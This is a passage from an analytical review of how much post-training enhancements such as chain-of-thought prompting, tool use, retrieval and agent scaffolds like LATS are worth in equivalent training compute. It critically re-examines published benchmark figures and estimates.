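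| SVAMP (word problems) | 48.2 | 46.7 | 69.4 | 0.9 |
| AQuA (algebra) | 25.6 | 22.4 | 25.2 | none: curve slopes down |

The survey's summary puts the gain above 9 on "many benchmarks", but only three of these ten reach that level, and the median of the nine usable figures is about 3. The two largest factors are the least reliable. On GSM8K, a ninefold increase in size raised the direct score by only 8 points, so reaching 29.9% requires extending the line far beyond the largest model. Wei and colleagues' rule of thumb is that written steps help most when the task is hard, the model is large and the scaling curve is fairly flat. A flat curve also raises the compute-equivalent gain by itself, because extra training then improves the score so little.

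Model size matters just as much. On GSM8K, step-by-step reasoning lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's score from 4.9% to 4.1%, so the equivalent gain in training compute was a factor below 1. It raised the largest model's score from 17.9% to 56.9%, which on the same line would be equivalent to a factor of about 26,000, so the method no longer works at that point.

Wei and colleagues concluded that chain-of-thought prompting needs a model with around 100 billion parameters, since smaller ones wrote fluent but illogical steps. That threshold is out of date. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the required size keeps falling, partly because developers now fine-tune models to reason in steps. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (Ariel, Hadad and colleagues, 2026) tested 29 open models with at most 35 billion parameters, and the one-third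 of models that benefited most gained an average of 69 points on GSM8K.

### The survey's second estimate

Davidson and colleagues had doubts about the PaLM figures and made a second estimate from Lanham and colleagues' data on a series of Anthropic models. They drew a line through the direct-answer scores of the models with 52 and 175 billion parameters, then found where the smaller model's score with reasoning fell on it. The gains were far lower:

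- 1.2 on MMLU
- 1.3 on LogiQA (logic questions from a civil service exam)
- 1.4 on TruthfulQA and on the easy part of ARC (school science)
- 1.5 on the harder part of ARC
- 1.7 on OpenBookQA (elementary science)
- 2.0 on HellaSwag
- 0.05 on AQuA

The last figure is meaningless, as Davidson and colleagues acknowledge. Without reasoning, the larger model scored lower on AQuA than the smaller one, so the line slopes downward and a better score corresponds to less compute. Yet in Lanham and colleagues' main experiment, reasoning raised a 175-billion-parameter model's AQuA score from 28% to 43%, the largest improvement on any of the eight tests. The 2.0 for HellaSwag also looks doubtful, because reasoning lowered the same model's score on that test by 4.7 points.

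Davidson and colleagues give two reasons for the gap between their estimates for PaLM and the Anthropic models. First, Google undertrained the largest PaLM model, using about 1.4 tokens per parameter compared with nearly 100 for the smallest, which made the curve too flat and the estimated gain too large. The Anthropic models probably had less of this problem. Second, Lanham and colleagues' tests, apart from AQuA, involve less mathematics and symbol manipulation than the PaLM tests.

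The choice of tests probably explains more of the gap. Every row of the PaLM table comes from the same undertrained models, yet the gains on CSQA and StrategyQA are only 1.6 and 2.9. On MMLU, reasoning lowered the untuned 540-billion-parameter PaLM's score from 71.3% to 62.9% (see the table of Flan results in the previous section). Lanham and colleagues found that reasoning changed the model's answer on more than 60% of AQuA questions but on fewer than 10% of those in OpenBookQA and both parts of ARC, which leaves little room for a gain on those tests.

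### How far the benefit is confined to mathematics

Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, searched 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences and found 110 that compared step-by-step reasoning with direct answers. Across the 1,218 experiments in those papers, reasoning added an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, such as sorting words or tracking a coin through a series of flips. It added 12.3 points in mathematics and 6.9 in logic. On everything else, the average score was 56.8 with reasoning and 56.1 without.

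Their own tests of 14 models on 20 datasets gave the same pattern. The improvement reached 66.9 points on GSM8K and 41.6 on MATH, a set of competition problems, but there was little or no improvement on common sense, language understanding and reading comprehension. MMLU scores also rose, but up to 95% of the total gain came from items with an equals sign in the question or the model's response. Ten of the models improved on StrategyQA, though its designers built it to need several steps.

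Sprague and colleagues also separated planning a solution from carrying it out. They had models write a plan, as a short program or a set of logical formulas, and then either answer at once or work through the plan step by step. On many datasets, most of the improvement came from working through the steps, which fits the serial computation explanation. Having a conventional program execute the plan usually worked better still.

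Reasoning can also lower scores by disrupting the format of an answer. *Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?* (2026) tested spatial reasoning at several levels. At one level, a reasoning prompt raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score from 10.2% to 42.7% but lowered Qwen2.5-7B's by 15.6 points. At the top level, most open models lost 14 to 27 points. The likely cause is that the reasoning used up tokens the models needed for the answer, which had to be in JSON, a strict data format. Mistral-7B's share of valid JSON answers fell from 70.4% to 7.3%.

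### Models that reason without being asked

All these comparisons need a direct answer as the baseline, but current models often reason even when told not to. Sprague and colleagues checked that their direct answers came early in the output. Ariel and colleagues looked at 20 published comparisons and found that 16 did nothing to prevent the model from reasoning before answering.

They therefore measured the gain against two baselines. In the first, the requested answer, the prompt asked for the final answer without working. In the second, the forced answer, they wrote the start of the reply themselves and generally cut the model off after 16 more tokens. On MATH-500, a selection of competition problems, 43% of requested answers ran past 16 tokens. These long answers were correct 38.0% of the time, compared with 17.7% for forced answers to the same questions and 46.9% for answers with a step-by-step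 prompt. So on those questions, the requested-answer baseline already included about 70% of the benefit of reasoning.

The most accurate model they tested was Qwen4-Max, a commercial model with a built-in reasoning mode, which they switched off.

| Test | Gain over requested answers (points) | Gain over forced answers (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1.4 | 6.1 |
| MATH-500 | 2.7 | 16.0 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (logic and language) | 8.0 | 16.2 |

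Ariel and colleagues don't convert these gains into training compute. If scores rose 15 points with every tenfold increase in compute, a gain of 2.7 points would be equivalent to training with 1.5 times as much compute, and a gain of 16.0 points to training with about 12 times as much. Neither baseline is perfect, because starting a model's reply for it can change the answer.

Solved examples can now lower accuracy for a related reason. When Ariel and colleagues put five questions with only their final answers in the prompt, average accuracy on GSM8K was 5.7 points lower than the requested baseline but 2.9 points higher than the forced one. The models copied the format of the examples and nearly stopped reasoning, and the share of long answers fell from 43.7% to 4.0%.

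The old PaLM baseline also used examples with bare answers, so it was probably close to forcing the model to answer without reasoning. The PaLM figures are therefore best read as estimates of what written reasoning is worth compared with none, and the 16-point difference on MATH-500 suggests that written reasoning still helps a lot in mathematics. A step-by-step prompt adds much less to a model that already reasons unprompted. According to Ariel and colleagues, the flagship models of three leading developers now reason by default, and users can no longer switch this off. Multiplying such a model's training compute by 9 for chain of thought would count the same improvement twice.

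## Calculators, code execution, search and retrieval

Step-by-step prompting lets a model work through a problem in stages, but the model still has to do its own arithmetic and rely on what it learned in pretraining. Tools can do some of the calculation and supply some of the information. The model writes a request as text, an external program carries it out and inserts the result, and the model continues from there.

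### How Toolformer learned to call tools

Ordinary web text contains no such requests, so a base model has to learn to write them. Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Toolformer*, had a model produce its own training examples. They used GPT-J, an open model with 6.7 billion parameters, and five tools: a calculator, a calendar, a Wikipedia search engine, a translation model and a question-answering system. The procedure had four steps:

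1. Show the model a few examples of text containing calls to a tool, followed by a new passage. Find the places in the passage where the model gives a high probability to starting a call, and sample several possible calls at each.
2. Run every call and record the result.
3. Keep a call only if it makes the text that follows easier to predict.
4. Insert the surviving calls and their results into the passages, and fine-tune the model on them.

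The test in the third step compares prediction errors (losses) over the next five tokens, with the nearest tokens counting most:

saving = (loss without the result) − (loss with the call and its result)

The first term is the lower of two losses, one with no call at all and one with the call but no result. A call is therefore kept only if the result itself lowers the loss by more than a set threshold. In a passage about the Nile, a question about the river's length returned "6,853 km" just before the text gave that number, which lowered the loss by 2.08. In a medical passage about "85 patients (23%)", the model divided 85 by 23, and the useless result raised the loss by 0.02.

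This method needs only a handful of human-written examples per tool, but it needs a lot of text. More than a million documents yielded only a few thousand useful calculator calls. Fine-tuning took about 10¹⁹ FLOP, or 0.07% of GPT-J's training compute. When Schick and colleagues repeated the procedure on smaller models, most tools began to help only at around 775 million parameters.

### Where Toolformer's 20, 7 and 1 come from

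Davidson and colleagues estimate that training took 1.5 × 10²² FLOP for GPT-J, 1.1 × 10²³ for Meta's OPT-66B and 3.1 × 10²³ for GPT-3. OPT-66B therefore used about 7 times as much compute as GPT-J, and GPT-3 about 20 times as much. Toolformer beat GPT-3 on tests of facts, mathematics and dates, so its gain on those tests is equivalent to more than 20 times the training compute. On question answering it beat OPT-66B but not GPT-3, so the gain there is equivalent to more than 7 times the training compute.

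The table shows part of the evidence, including Toolformer's scores with its tools switched off.

| Test | GPT-J | Toolformer, tools off | Toolformer, tools on | OPT-66B | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-REx (completing facts) | 31.9 | 34.9 | 53.5 | 30.1 | 39.8 |
| ASDiv (word problems) | 7.5 | 14.8 | 40.4 | 6.0 | 14.0 |
| SVAMP (word problems) | 5.2 | 6.3 | 29.4 | 4.9 | 10.0 |
| WebQuestions | 18.5 | 18.9 | 26.3 | 18.6 | 29.0 |
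| Natural Questions | 12.8 | 12.6 | 17.7 | 11.4 | 22.6 |
| TriviaQA | 43.9 | 46.7 | 48.8 | 45.7 | 65.9 |
| DATESET (working out dates) | 3.9 | 5.9 | 27.3 | 1.3 | 0.8 |

The three base models came from different developers, which greatly affects the comparison. Toolformer beat OPT on all three question-answering tests even with its tools disabled, so the same comparison would give a gain of more than 7 without any tool use. GPT-J with no enhancements also beat OPT on the fact and word-problem tests.

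The bound of 20 for mathematics is also weak because none of the models received solved examples, which held down GPT-3's scores. Google's PaLM-62B took about 2.9 × 10²³ FLOP to train, 19 times as much as GPT-J. With solved examples in the prompt but no tools or written reasoning, it scored 58.7% on ASDiv and 48.2% on SVAMP, well above Toolformer. Toolformer might also have done better with examples, but a gain of more than 20 over a model given solved examples looks doubtful.

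Comparing the same model with tools on and off is more informative. The calculator raised the ASDiv score from 14.8% to 40.4%, and Wikipedia search raised the Natural Questions score from 12.6% to 17.7%. The improvement on T-REx is harder to interpret because Toolformer passed 98.1% of the fact-completion questions to its question-answering tool, Atlas, which is also a language model. The compute-equivalent gain doesn't include the compute used to train Atlas.

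For translation, the survey reports a gain of about 1. The test consisted of questions in six languages about a paragraph in English. Access to the translator raised the score by 0.2 to 1.8 points, but fine-tuning had already made the model worse in some languages, and Toolformer ended up below plain GPT-J in German, Chinese and Arabic. GPT-3 scored under 4% in five of the six languages, mostly because it failed to answer in English. Davidson and colleagues were right to ignore the pair comparison here, since applying it mechanically would have produced another "more than 20".

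### Running a program instead of calculating

Toolformer could make only one call per question, so its calculator was of limited use for problems with several steps. *PAL* (Gao, Madaan and colleagues, 2022) had the model write a whole program, after a prompt containing a few problems solved in Python. To find how much money someone with $23 has left after buying five bagels at $3 each, the model writes code that stores the three numbers, multiplies the price by the number of bagels and subtracts the result from $23. A Python interpreter runs the program and returns the answer. The method requires no fine-tuning. Another group published a very similar technique, Program of Thoughts, shortly afterwards.

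Gao and colleagues tested three kinds of prompt on the same model, OpenAI's Codex. GSM-Hard is the set of GSM8K word problems with one number in each replaced by a random integer of up to seven digits.

| Test | Direct answer | Written steps | Program and interpreter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 19.7 | 65.6 | 72.0 |
| GSM-Hard | 5.0 | 23.1 | 61.2 |
| Date understanding | 49.9 | 64.8 | 76.2 |
| Object counting | 37.6 | 73.0 | 96.7 |

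Larger numbers mostly caused errors in arithmetic rather than in reasoning. In 16 of 25 cases that Gao and colleagues examined, the model wrote nearly the same reasoning with the original numbers and with the larger ones. When the model had to work out the result of its program itself, without the interpreter, its GSM8K score fell from 72.0% to 23.2%. The model also needs to be good at programming. An early, weaker GPT-3 model did better with ordinary written steps than with programs.

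The compute-equivalent gain can't be properly estimated from these results because OpenAI has not published Codex's training compute. PAL beat the 540-billion-parameter PaLM, which scored 56.9% on GSM8K with written steps, but Codex also beat it without the interpreter. PaLM's scaling curve allows a rough estimate. Its GSM8K score with written steps rose by 27 points between 62 and 540 billion parameters. At that rate, the interpreter's 6.4-point gain on GSM8K is worth about 1.7 times the training compute, and its 38.1-point gain on GSM-Hard about 21 times. The second figure is probably too low, because it seems likely that extra pretraining improves long arithmetic more slowly than it improves GSM8K scores.

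The gain on GSM8K also overlaps with gains from other techniques. When the model answered each question 40 times and submitted its most common answer, the interpreter's lead over written reasoning steps shrank from 6.4 points to 2.4.

### WebGPT and the missing baseline

*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) gave GPT-3 a text-only browser to look up information. At each step, the model receives the question, a summary of its progress and part of a web page. It replies with a command, such as searching Bing, following a link, scrolling or quoting a passage. When it stops browsing, it writes an answer from the passages it has quoted.

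A base model isn't trained to use these commands, so OpenAI collected about 6,000 demonstrations of people using the browser, mostly to answer questions from ELI5, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Fine-tuning on these demonstrations took about 0.01% of GPT-3's pretraining compute. OpenAI also trained a reward model on people's choices between two answers.

The survey's gain of about 13 on ELI5 comes from a chart of reward-model scores. Davidson and colleagues noticed that using eight times as many demonstrations improved the score more than replacing the 13-billion-parameter model with the 175-billion-parameter one. This is consistent with the trends that Nakano and colleagues report, in which each doubling of the demonstrations added about 0.13 to the score and each doubling of model size added about 0.09. At those rates, eight times the demonstrations would add 0.39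 and 13 times the parameters would add 0.34.

But every model in this comparison had the browser, so the figure of 13 measures the value of more training in how to browse, not the value of browsing itself. To measure the value of the browser, we would need the scores of GPT-3 models without one on the same questions.

The figure of more than 220 on TruthfulQA does compare models with and without the browser. WebGPT with 760 million parameters gave a higher share of true answers, and of answers both true and informative, than GPT-3 with 175 billion. However, several things other than the browser could have contributed:

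- WebGPT submitted the best of four answers according to the reward model, while GPT-3 had one attempt.
- People graded WebGPT's answers, while an automatic metric graded GPT-3's. Nakano and colleagues did this because the metric was unreliable for answers in WebGPT's style.
- The share of true and informative answers did not rise with size for GPT-3, so the 175-billion-parameter model was no harder to beat than a much smaller one.

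The third point alone makes the number meaningless, because if more compute doesn't raise the unenhanced model's score, no amount of compute will bring it up to the enhanced model's score.

### RETRO and overlapping text

*Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens* (Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues, 2021) describes RETRO, a model that searches automatically as it processes text, rather than by writing commands as a browsing model does. RETRO splits the text into chunks of 64 tokens. BERT, a small language model, converts each chunk into a list of numbers representing its content, and the system finds the database passages with the most similar numbers. Extra layers in the main model then use those passages, and the text that originally followed them, to help predict the next chunk.

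Developers can add this to an existing model by freezing its parameters and training only the new layers. DeepMind did so with 3% as many sequences as it had used in pretraining. All the models had the same amount of training text, so the survey could use ratios of size:

- On C4, a collection of web pages, the 172-million-parameter retrieval model beat the 1.5-billion-parameter baseline, a gain of 8. The 425-million-parameter retrieval model beat the 7.5-billion-parameter baseline, a gain of 17.
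- On Wikitext103, a set of Wikipedia articles, the smallest retrieval model beat the largest baseline, a gain of 43.
- On LAMBADA (predicting a passage's last word) and on a set of news summaries, retrieval made almost no difference.

These ratios use the models' sizes after DeepMind added the retrieval layers. The compute-equivalent gain excludes the compute used by the enhancement, so it should be calculated from the original sizes. The four models originally had 132 million, 368 million, 1.3 billion and 7.0 billion parameters, which give gains of about 10 and 19 on C4 and 53 on Wikitext103.

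A bigger concern is that the database may contain the test text. DeepMind removed the Wikitext103 test articles from its copy of Wikipedia, along with any document that closely resembled a test document, but partial copies from elsewhere on the web remained. In a separate experiment on Wikitext103, Borgeaud and colleagues changed only the database. Perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, was 23.0 without retrieval, 19.0 when retrieving from Wikipedia, 15.0 with a tenth of the full database and 3.9 with all of it. A perplexity of 3.9 is extremely low for prose, and Borgeaud and colleagues attribute it partly to overlap between the database and the test text.

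Overlap doesn't explain all of RETRO's advantage over its baseline. RETRO still did better on passages that shared fewer than eight consecutive tokens with the closest text in the database, and on Wikipedia articles written or heavily edited after DeepMind had collected its data. The gains on C4 are therefore more credible than the figure of 43, although C4 also contains some overlap.

Lifland, Becker and Campos, in *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, also attribute the 43 to very similar text in the training corpus. They estimate that on an average task WebGPT would be worth 8, Toolformer 7 and RETRO 2, but describe these figures as very rough. For WebGPT, they assumed a gain of 20 on question answering, which they counted as two-fifths of what matters, and multiplied 20 by 2/5 to get 8. Averaging ratios this way is questionable. If the gain is 20 on two-fifths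 of tasks and 1 on the rest, the geometric mean, the usual average for multipliers, is only 3.3.

### Measuring retrieval with a proper scaling curve

Later researchers avoided most of these problems by training their own series of models. In *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier*, Fang, Voice and colleagues (2025) trained five models on the same mixture of web pages, papers, Wikipedia and mathematics, then let each model retrieve passages from that data while answering questions. They fitted a scaling curve to the models' MMLU scores without retrieval and used it to estimate how much more training compute would have produced the same improvement.

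| Training compute (FLOP) | MMLU without retrieval | MMLU with retrieval | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 × 10²¹ | 48.7 | 60.6 | 5.3 |
| 1.9 × 10²² | 60.2 | 69.4 | 7.2 |
| 7.0 × 10²² | 66.2 | 74.1 | 4.7 |
| 1.7 × 10²³ | 71.1 | 77.8 | 4.2 |
| 7.3 × 10²³ | 76.3 | 81.9 | 2.9 |

The gain averages 4.9 but declines from the second model onwards. The largest model used only a little over twice GPT-3's compute, so a current frontier model might gain much less on this test. By contrast, Borgeaud and colleagues found that RETRO's benefit stayed constant up to 7 billion parameters, but they measured text prediction.

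Contamination explains little of the MMLU gain. Fang and colleagues found 14.1% of the MMLU questions in their data, but the gain hardly changed when they removed retrieved documents that overlapped with the questions. The average gain was 6.2 in science and mathematics and only 2.5 in the humanities, although retrieval might be expected to help most with plain recall. They suggest that scientific knowledge may be harder to absorb in pretraining, or that the longer prompt lets the model do more processing in addition to supplying facts.

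The calculation leaves out the compute used to train the models that find and rank the passages. Fang and colleagues used two from the Qwen3 family, each with 0.6 billion parameters. If their developer pretrained them on 36 trillion tokens, as it did Qwen3-4B, each took about 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, which is more than each of three of the five models in the experiment took. Some of the measured gain may therefore come from compute that another developer used. This is not an objection to using retrieval, since such models can be reused indefinitely.

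Fang and colleagues also tested an existing model, Llama 3.1 8B, with written reasoning in every case. Retrieval with reranking, in which a second model reorders the passages by relevance, raised its score from 71.6% to 77.7% on MMLU, from 48.7% to 56.8% on the MATH-500 competition problems and from 30.6% to 34.8% on GPQA, a set of hard science questions. Only the MMLU result can be converted into compute, and the conversion is rough because the curve comes from a different family of models. Retrieval with reranking is worth a factor of about 3.6 in compute, and majority voting alone is worth a factor of 2.1. Together they are worth a factor of about 8, slightly more than their product, so they seem to overlap very little on this test.

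*Scaling Retrieval-Based Language Models with a Trillion-Token Datastore* (Shao, He and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study, found less benefit on exam questions. It gave several models access to 1.4 trillion tokens of text. With retrieval, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 beat the 13-billion-parameter version without it on TriviaQA and Natural Questions, so the compute gain on those benchmarks is at least 1.9x. On MMLU and medical exam questions, the smaller model with retrieval did not beat the larger one without it. Shao and colleagues suspect that their database lacked suitable material for those exams. They also used a much smaller retrieval model than Fang and colleagues and, in the main experiments, no reranking.

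Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, asked how a developer should divide a limited supply of text between pretraining and a retrieval database. They trained models with 30 million to 3 billion parameters on up to 100 billion tokens, and calculated how many pretraining tokens each token in the database replaced:

tokens saved = (pretraining tokens needed to match the retrieval model − pretraining tokens used) / tokens in the database

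Retrieval was a poor substitute for pretraining in models trained on little text. In models trained on more than about five tokens per parameter, each database token replaced several pretraining tokens. This ratio differs from the compute-equivalent gain. For example, if a model trained on 20 billion tokens, with a database of 1 billion, performs like one of the same size trained on 23 billion without retrieval, each database token has replaced three pretraining tokens. The gain in training compute is only 23/20, or 1.15.

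In the median case, a database with one token per parameter provided 91% of the largest improvement observed, so larger databases added little. For models with at least 728 million parameters, retrieving from text already used in pretraining kept 72–92% of the benefit of retrieving from unseen text. Like the results of Fang and colleagues, this suggests that pretraining leaves much of the information in its data unused.

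With retrieval, smaller models improved more in the probability they gave to the correct answer, while larger models improved more in how often they chose it. A gain calculated from text prediction, like RETRO's, may therefore be a poor guide to the gain in correct answers.

### Tasks that no amount of pretraining would solve

DATESET, one of Toolformer's tests, asks questions such as what day of the week it was 30 days ago. Answering requires today's date, which a model can't learn in advance from its training text. GPT-3 scored 0.8% and Toolformer 27.3%, and the survey counts this result toward its gain of more than 20. No amount of pretraining compute would let the unenhanced model catch up on this test, so the gain has no finite value, and any other lower bound would be as true as "more than 20".

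The comparison also overstates the calendar's value, because simply typing the date into GPT-3's prompt would have given both models the same information. The test would then have measured how well they calculate with dates. Similarly, when a search question concerns events after the end of training, giving the unenhanced model the relevant article would separate access to the information from skill in using it.

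SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, is a less clear case. Retrieval raised Llama 3.1 8B's score from 1.5% to 74.0%. The answers were in public text such as Wikipedia, so a model trained with more compute could have memorized more of them, and a finite compute ratio may exist. But estimating it would require models that score far above 1.5% without retrieval.

Davidson and colleagues left many agents that operate software or laboratory equipment without an estimate, because a bare language model can't do such tasks at all. For a tool that makes a task possible, the success rate with the tool and the cost of using it are more informative than a multiple of training compute.

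## Agent scaffolds

An agent scaffold is a program that manages a model's whole attempt at a task, whereas a tool such as a calculator or search engine supplies one missing piece of the answer. The scaffold sends the model a prompt, carries out the action the model writes, adds the result to the next prompt, and determines when to stop. It may also keep notes between steps, shorten long conversations, call other models, or start again after a failure. Adding a scaffold requires no training and therefore no upfront compute, but running it can take dozens of model calls for one task.

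One of the simplest scaffolds, ReAct, is a loop in which the model writes a short thought and an action, sees the result and continues. Reflexion adds a step after each failed attempt, in which the model reviews its actions and their outcome and writes down what it should have done differently. That note is included in its prompt on the next attempt. Both scaffolds work on one attempt at a time, while Language Agent Tree Search (LATS), the only scaffold with a figure in the 2023 survey's table, explores many at once.

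### How LATS searches

Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning, Acting, and Planning in Language Models*, adapted Monte Carlo tree search, a method known from programs that play Go. The search builds a tree in which each branch is an action and each node stores everything the agent has done and observed up to that point. To go back to an earlier node, the scaffold only has to send the model the earlier text again. Each round has up to six steps:

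1. **Select.** Starting from the root, follow the branch with the highest priority until reaching a node with no branches yet.
2. **Expand.** Have the model propose several actions from there, run each one and record the results as new nodes.
3. **Evaluate.** Have the model score each new node after seeing the result. The scaffold combines this score with a measure of how often the model proposed the same action.
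4. **Simulate.** Continue from the best node until the attempt succeeds or fails.
5. **Update.** Pass the outcome back up the tree, adjusting the average value of every node along the path.
6. **Reflect.** After a failure, have the model write down what went wrong, and include the note in later prompts.

The search ends when an attempt succeeds or the budget runs out. The priority in the first step is

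priority = average value + w × √(ln(visits to the parent node) / visits to this node)

The second term favors branches the search has rarely tried, and the constant w sets how strongly it favors them. Suppose w is 1 and the search has passed through a node eight times, taking branch A six times and branch B twice. If A has an average value of 0.6 and B of 0.5, their priorities are about 1.19 and 1.52, so the search tries B next even though A has done better so far.

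LATS uses only part of this method on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python programming problems. Each action is a complete program, so LATS skips simulation. The model first writes roughly four tests of its own, and a program's value is the share of these tests it passes. LATS generates five programs per round for up to eight rounds, then submits the one with the highest value to be graded on HumanEval's own tests.

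### The figure of 10 on HumanEval

HumanEval is convenient for estimating the gain from a scaffold because its problems ask for short programs, which a model can also write without one. In the first version of the LATS paper, GPT-3.5 with LATS solved 86.9% of the problems, more than GPT-4 solved with an ordinary prompt. Davidson and colleagues took GPT-4's training compute to be about ten times GPT-3.5's, which implies that the gain from LATS was equivalent to increasing training compute more than tenfold.

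The ratio of 10 between GPT-4's training compute and GPT-3.5's is a guess based on common outside estimates of 2 × 10²⁵ and 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the ratio were 5, the same scores would give a gain of more than 5.

The scores are also uncertain. Lifland and colleagues found four papers that tested plain GPT-4 on HumanEval, with results of 67%, 80%, 82% and 87%. An earlier version of the LATS paper reported a score for GPT-3.5 with LATS that was far above the lowest of these and level with the highest. The final version lowered that score to 83.8%, which is higher than three of the four.

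Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) then reran everything under the same conditions in *AI Agents That Matter*, and the order reversed. Plain GPT-4 averaged 89.6% and GPT-3.5 with LATS 80.4%. With the June 2023 versions of both models, the scores were 86.5% and 77.4%. An error in the original evaluation partly explains the reversal. For some problems, the evaluation ran only a subset of HumanEval's tests, so it accepted some incorrect programs. Kapoor and colleagues estimate the effect at about 3 points.

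A scaling curve can provide an estimate of how much LATS adds to GPT-3.5, even though GPT-3.5 with LATS scores below GPT-4. Lifland and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve to the HumanEval scores of 11 models. On this curve, each tenfold increase in training compute multiplies the odds of solving a problem by about 3.2. (Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a 75% chance means odds of 3.) They estimated a gain of about 20 for LATS on HumanEval and about 5 for Reflexion. The estimates in the table use the slope of their curve for both the older scores and the rerun.

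| Scores | Model | Without LATS | With LATS | Gain implied by the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published in 2023 | GPT-3.5 | 48.1 | 86.9 | ~50 |
| Published in 2023 | GPT-4 | 79 (mean of four) | 94.4 | ~20 |
| Rerun, June 2023 models | GPT-3.5 | 75.2 | 77.4 | 1.3 |
| Rerun, June 2023 models | GPT-4 | 86.5 | 83.5 | 0.6 |
| Rerun, 2024 models | GPT-3.5 | 73.9 | 80.4 | 2.1 |
| Rerun, 2024 models | GPT-4 | 89.6 | 88.0 | 0.7 |

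The values below 1 probably mean no measurable gain rather than harm. The 1.6-point difference in the last row amounts to fewer than three problems, and individual runs of LATS with that model ranged from 82.3% to 91.5%. The curve is also rough because it combines models from several developers and relies on the same guesses about OpenAI's training compute.

Most of the drop for GPT-3.5 comes from the rerun's higher baseline score. Keeping the original 86.9% for LATS but using the rerun's score of about 75% for the model alone reduces the gain from 50 to about 5. The original baseline of 48.1% is from OpenAI's March 2023 report, while the rerun used later versions of the model and a prompt that included the example tests. Later versions may also have seen more of the benchmark in training.

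### What plain retrying achieves

The survey estimated that LATS multiplies inference compute by 80, based on eight rounds, five programs per round and two model calls per program. Lifland and colleagues calculated a factor of 168, from 8 × (4 × 5 + 1), and the developers of LATS confirmed that this was about right. In the rerun, LATS with the 2024 models cost about 70 times as much as GPT-4 alone and about 190 times as much as GPT-3.5 alone, a range similar to the two compute estimates.

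A model that gets dozens of attempts should do better than one that gets a single attempt, whatever the scaffold does in between. Kapoor and colleagues therefore added three baselines with no planning, reflection or debugging. All three check a program against the example tests in the problem description and try again if it fails:

- "Retry" sends GPT-4 the same prompt up to five times.
- "Warming" does the same but makes the model's output gradually more random.
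- "Escalation" starts with a small, cheap model and moves up through three larger ones, ending with GPT-4.

They compared these with LATS, Reflexion and LDB, which runs a program piece by piece to locate the error. The costs are totals for all 164 problems.

| Approach | 2024 models: accuracy | Cost | June 2023 models: accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 89.6 | $1.93 | 86.5 | $2.94 |
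| Retry | 92.0 | $2.51 | 88.8 | $3.95 |
| Warming | 93.2 | $2.45 | 90.6 | $3.88 |
| Escalation | 85.0 | $0.27 | 87.6 | $0.42 |
| Reflexion with GPT-4 | 87.8 | $3.90 | 80.2 | $8.29 |
| LDB with GPT-4 | 93.3 | $6.36 | 91.2 | $9.31 |
| LATS with GPT-4 | 88.0 | $134.50 | 83.5 | $360.02 |
| LATS with GPT-3.5 | 80.4 | $9.49 | 77.4 | $8.97 |

None of the scaffolds was significantly more accurate than warming, and LATS with GPT-4 cost more than 50 times as much as warming. Even with GPT-3.5, LATS cost about three to five times as much as a single answer from GPT-4, which was more accurate. Kapoor and colleagues concluded that nobody had shown that planning and reflection, rather than extra attempts, caused the improvements reported on HumanEval.

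That conclusion comes from an easy benchmark. GPT-4 alone solves almost nine in ten of the problems, so a better scaffold has little room to improve the score. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that reflection and debugging may help on harder programming tasks. Retrying also depends on having example tests, which most real tasks lack.

A scaffold can contain part of the solution. On WebArena, a set of tasks on copies of popular websites, the leading agent in 2024 was STeP. It scored 35.8%, more than double the score of the best agent in the original WebArena paper. Its developers had written procedures for the benchmark's particular tasks. For example, to open a user's profile on the copy of Reddit, the agent added a fixed ending to the web address. This design was reasonable for a known set of tasks, but it would break if the site's addresses changed. Much of STeP's lead came from people's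 knowledge of the test, so that lead has no natural equivalent in training compute.

### The figure of 400 on HotpotQA

The survey text also gives a much larger figure for LATS, on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from at least two Wikipedia articles. GPT-3.5 scored 32% with ReAct and 71% with a version of LATS that first reasons from memory and then, if that fails, searches Wikipedia. To convert the 39 points into compute, Davidson and colleagues took from another paper the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with plain prompts, which was 15 points. Assuming again that GPT-4 used ten times the compute, they calculated

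gain = 10^(39/15) ≈ 400

They call the estimate very uncertain because the curve has only two points. A straight line fits any two points perfectly, so the data can't show whether the line is right, and reaching 71% means extending it far beyond GPT-4. The guessed compute ratio matters even more than it did on HumanEval, because the formula raises it to the power of 2.6. A ratio of 5 would give a gain of 66, and a ratio of 20 would give 2,400. The test also had only 100 questions. Treating the two scores as independent samples gives a margin of error of about 13 points either way on their difference, which alone widens the estimate to a range of about 55 to 2,800.

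The test conditions were also generous, because the agent received feedback after each answer on whether it was correct, and LATS could make up to 50 attempts. Zhou and colleagues gave the other agents the same feedback, so their comparison between scaffolds is fair, but a user with a real question can't provide that feedback. They also tested ReAct with 250 attempts, to match 50 attempts with five branches at each step. It scored 42%, while LATS built on ReAct alone scored 63%. By the survey's slope, that 21-point difference is equivalent to a 25-fold increase in training compute.

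This comparison suggests that the search adds something beyond extra attempts. When Zhou and colleagues removed the model's scoring of nodes, the result fell from 63% to 37%. Using a simpler search method lowered it to 42%, and removing reflection lowered it by only 5 points. Lifland and colleagues used the same 15-point slope to estimate a gain of about 86 for Reflexion on HotpotQA, so that figure has the same weaknesses. It includes a factor of about 4 for the ReAct loop.

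### Scaffolds in 2026

Current scaffolds are much more elaborate than LATS, and people mostly use them for tasks that take many steps. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues still quote the estimated tenfold gain for LATS in the introduction to their analysis of newer scaffolds. They used the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which records the accuracy and cost of 18 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and DeepSeek on benchmarks in programming, web browsing, science and other areas. It typically runs a model with two scaffolds: a general one in which the model acts by writing Python code, and one designed for the benchmark.

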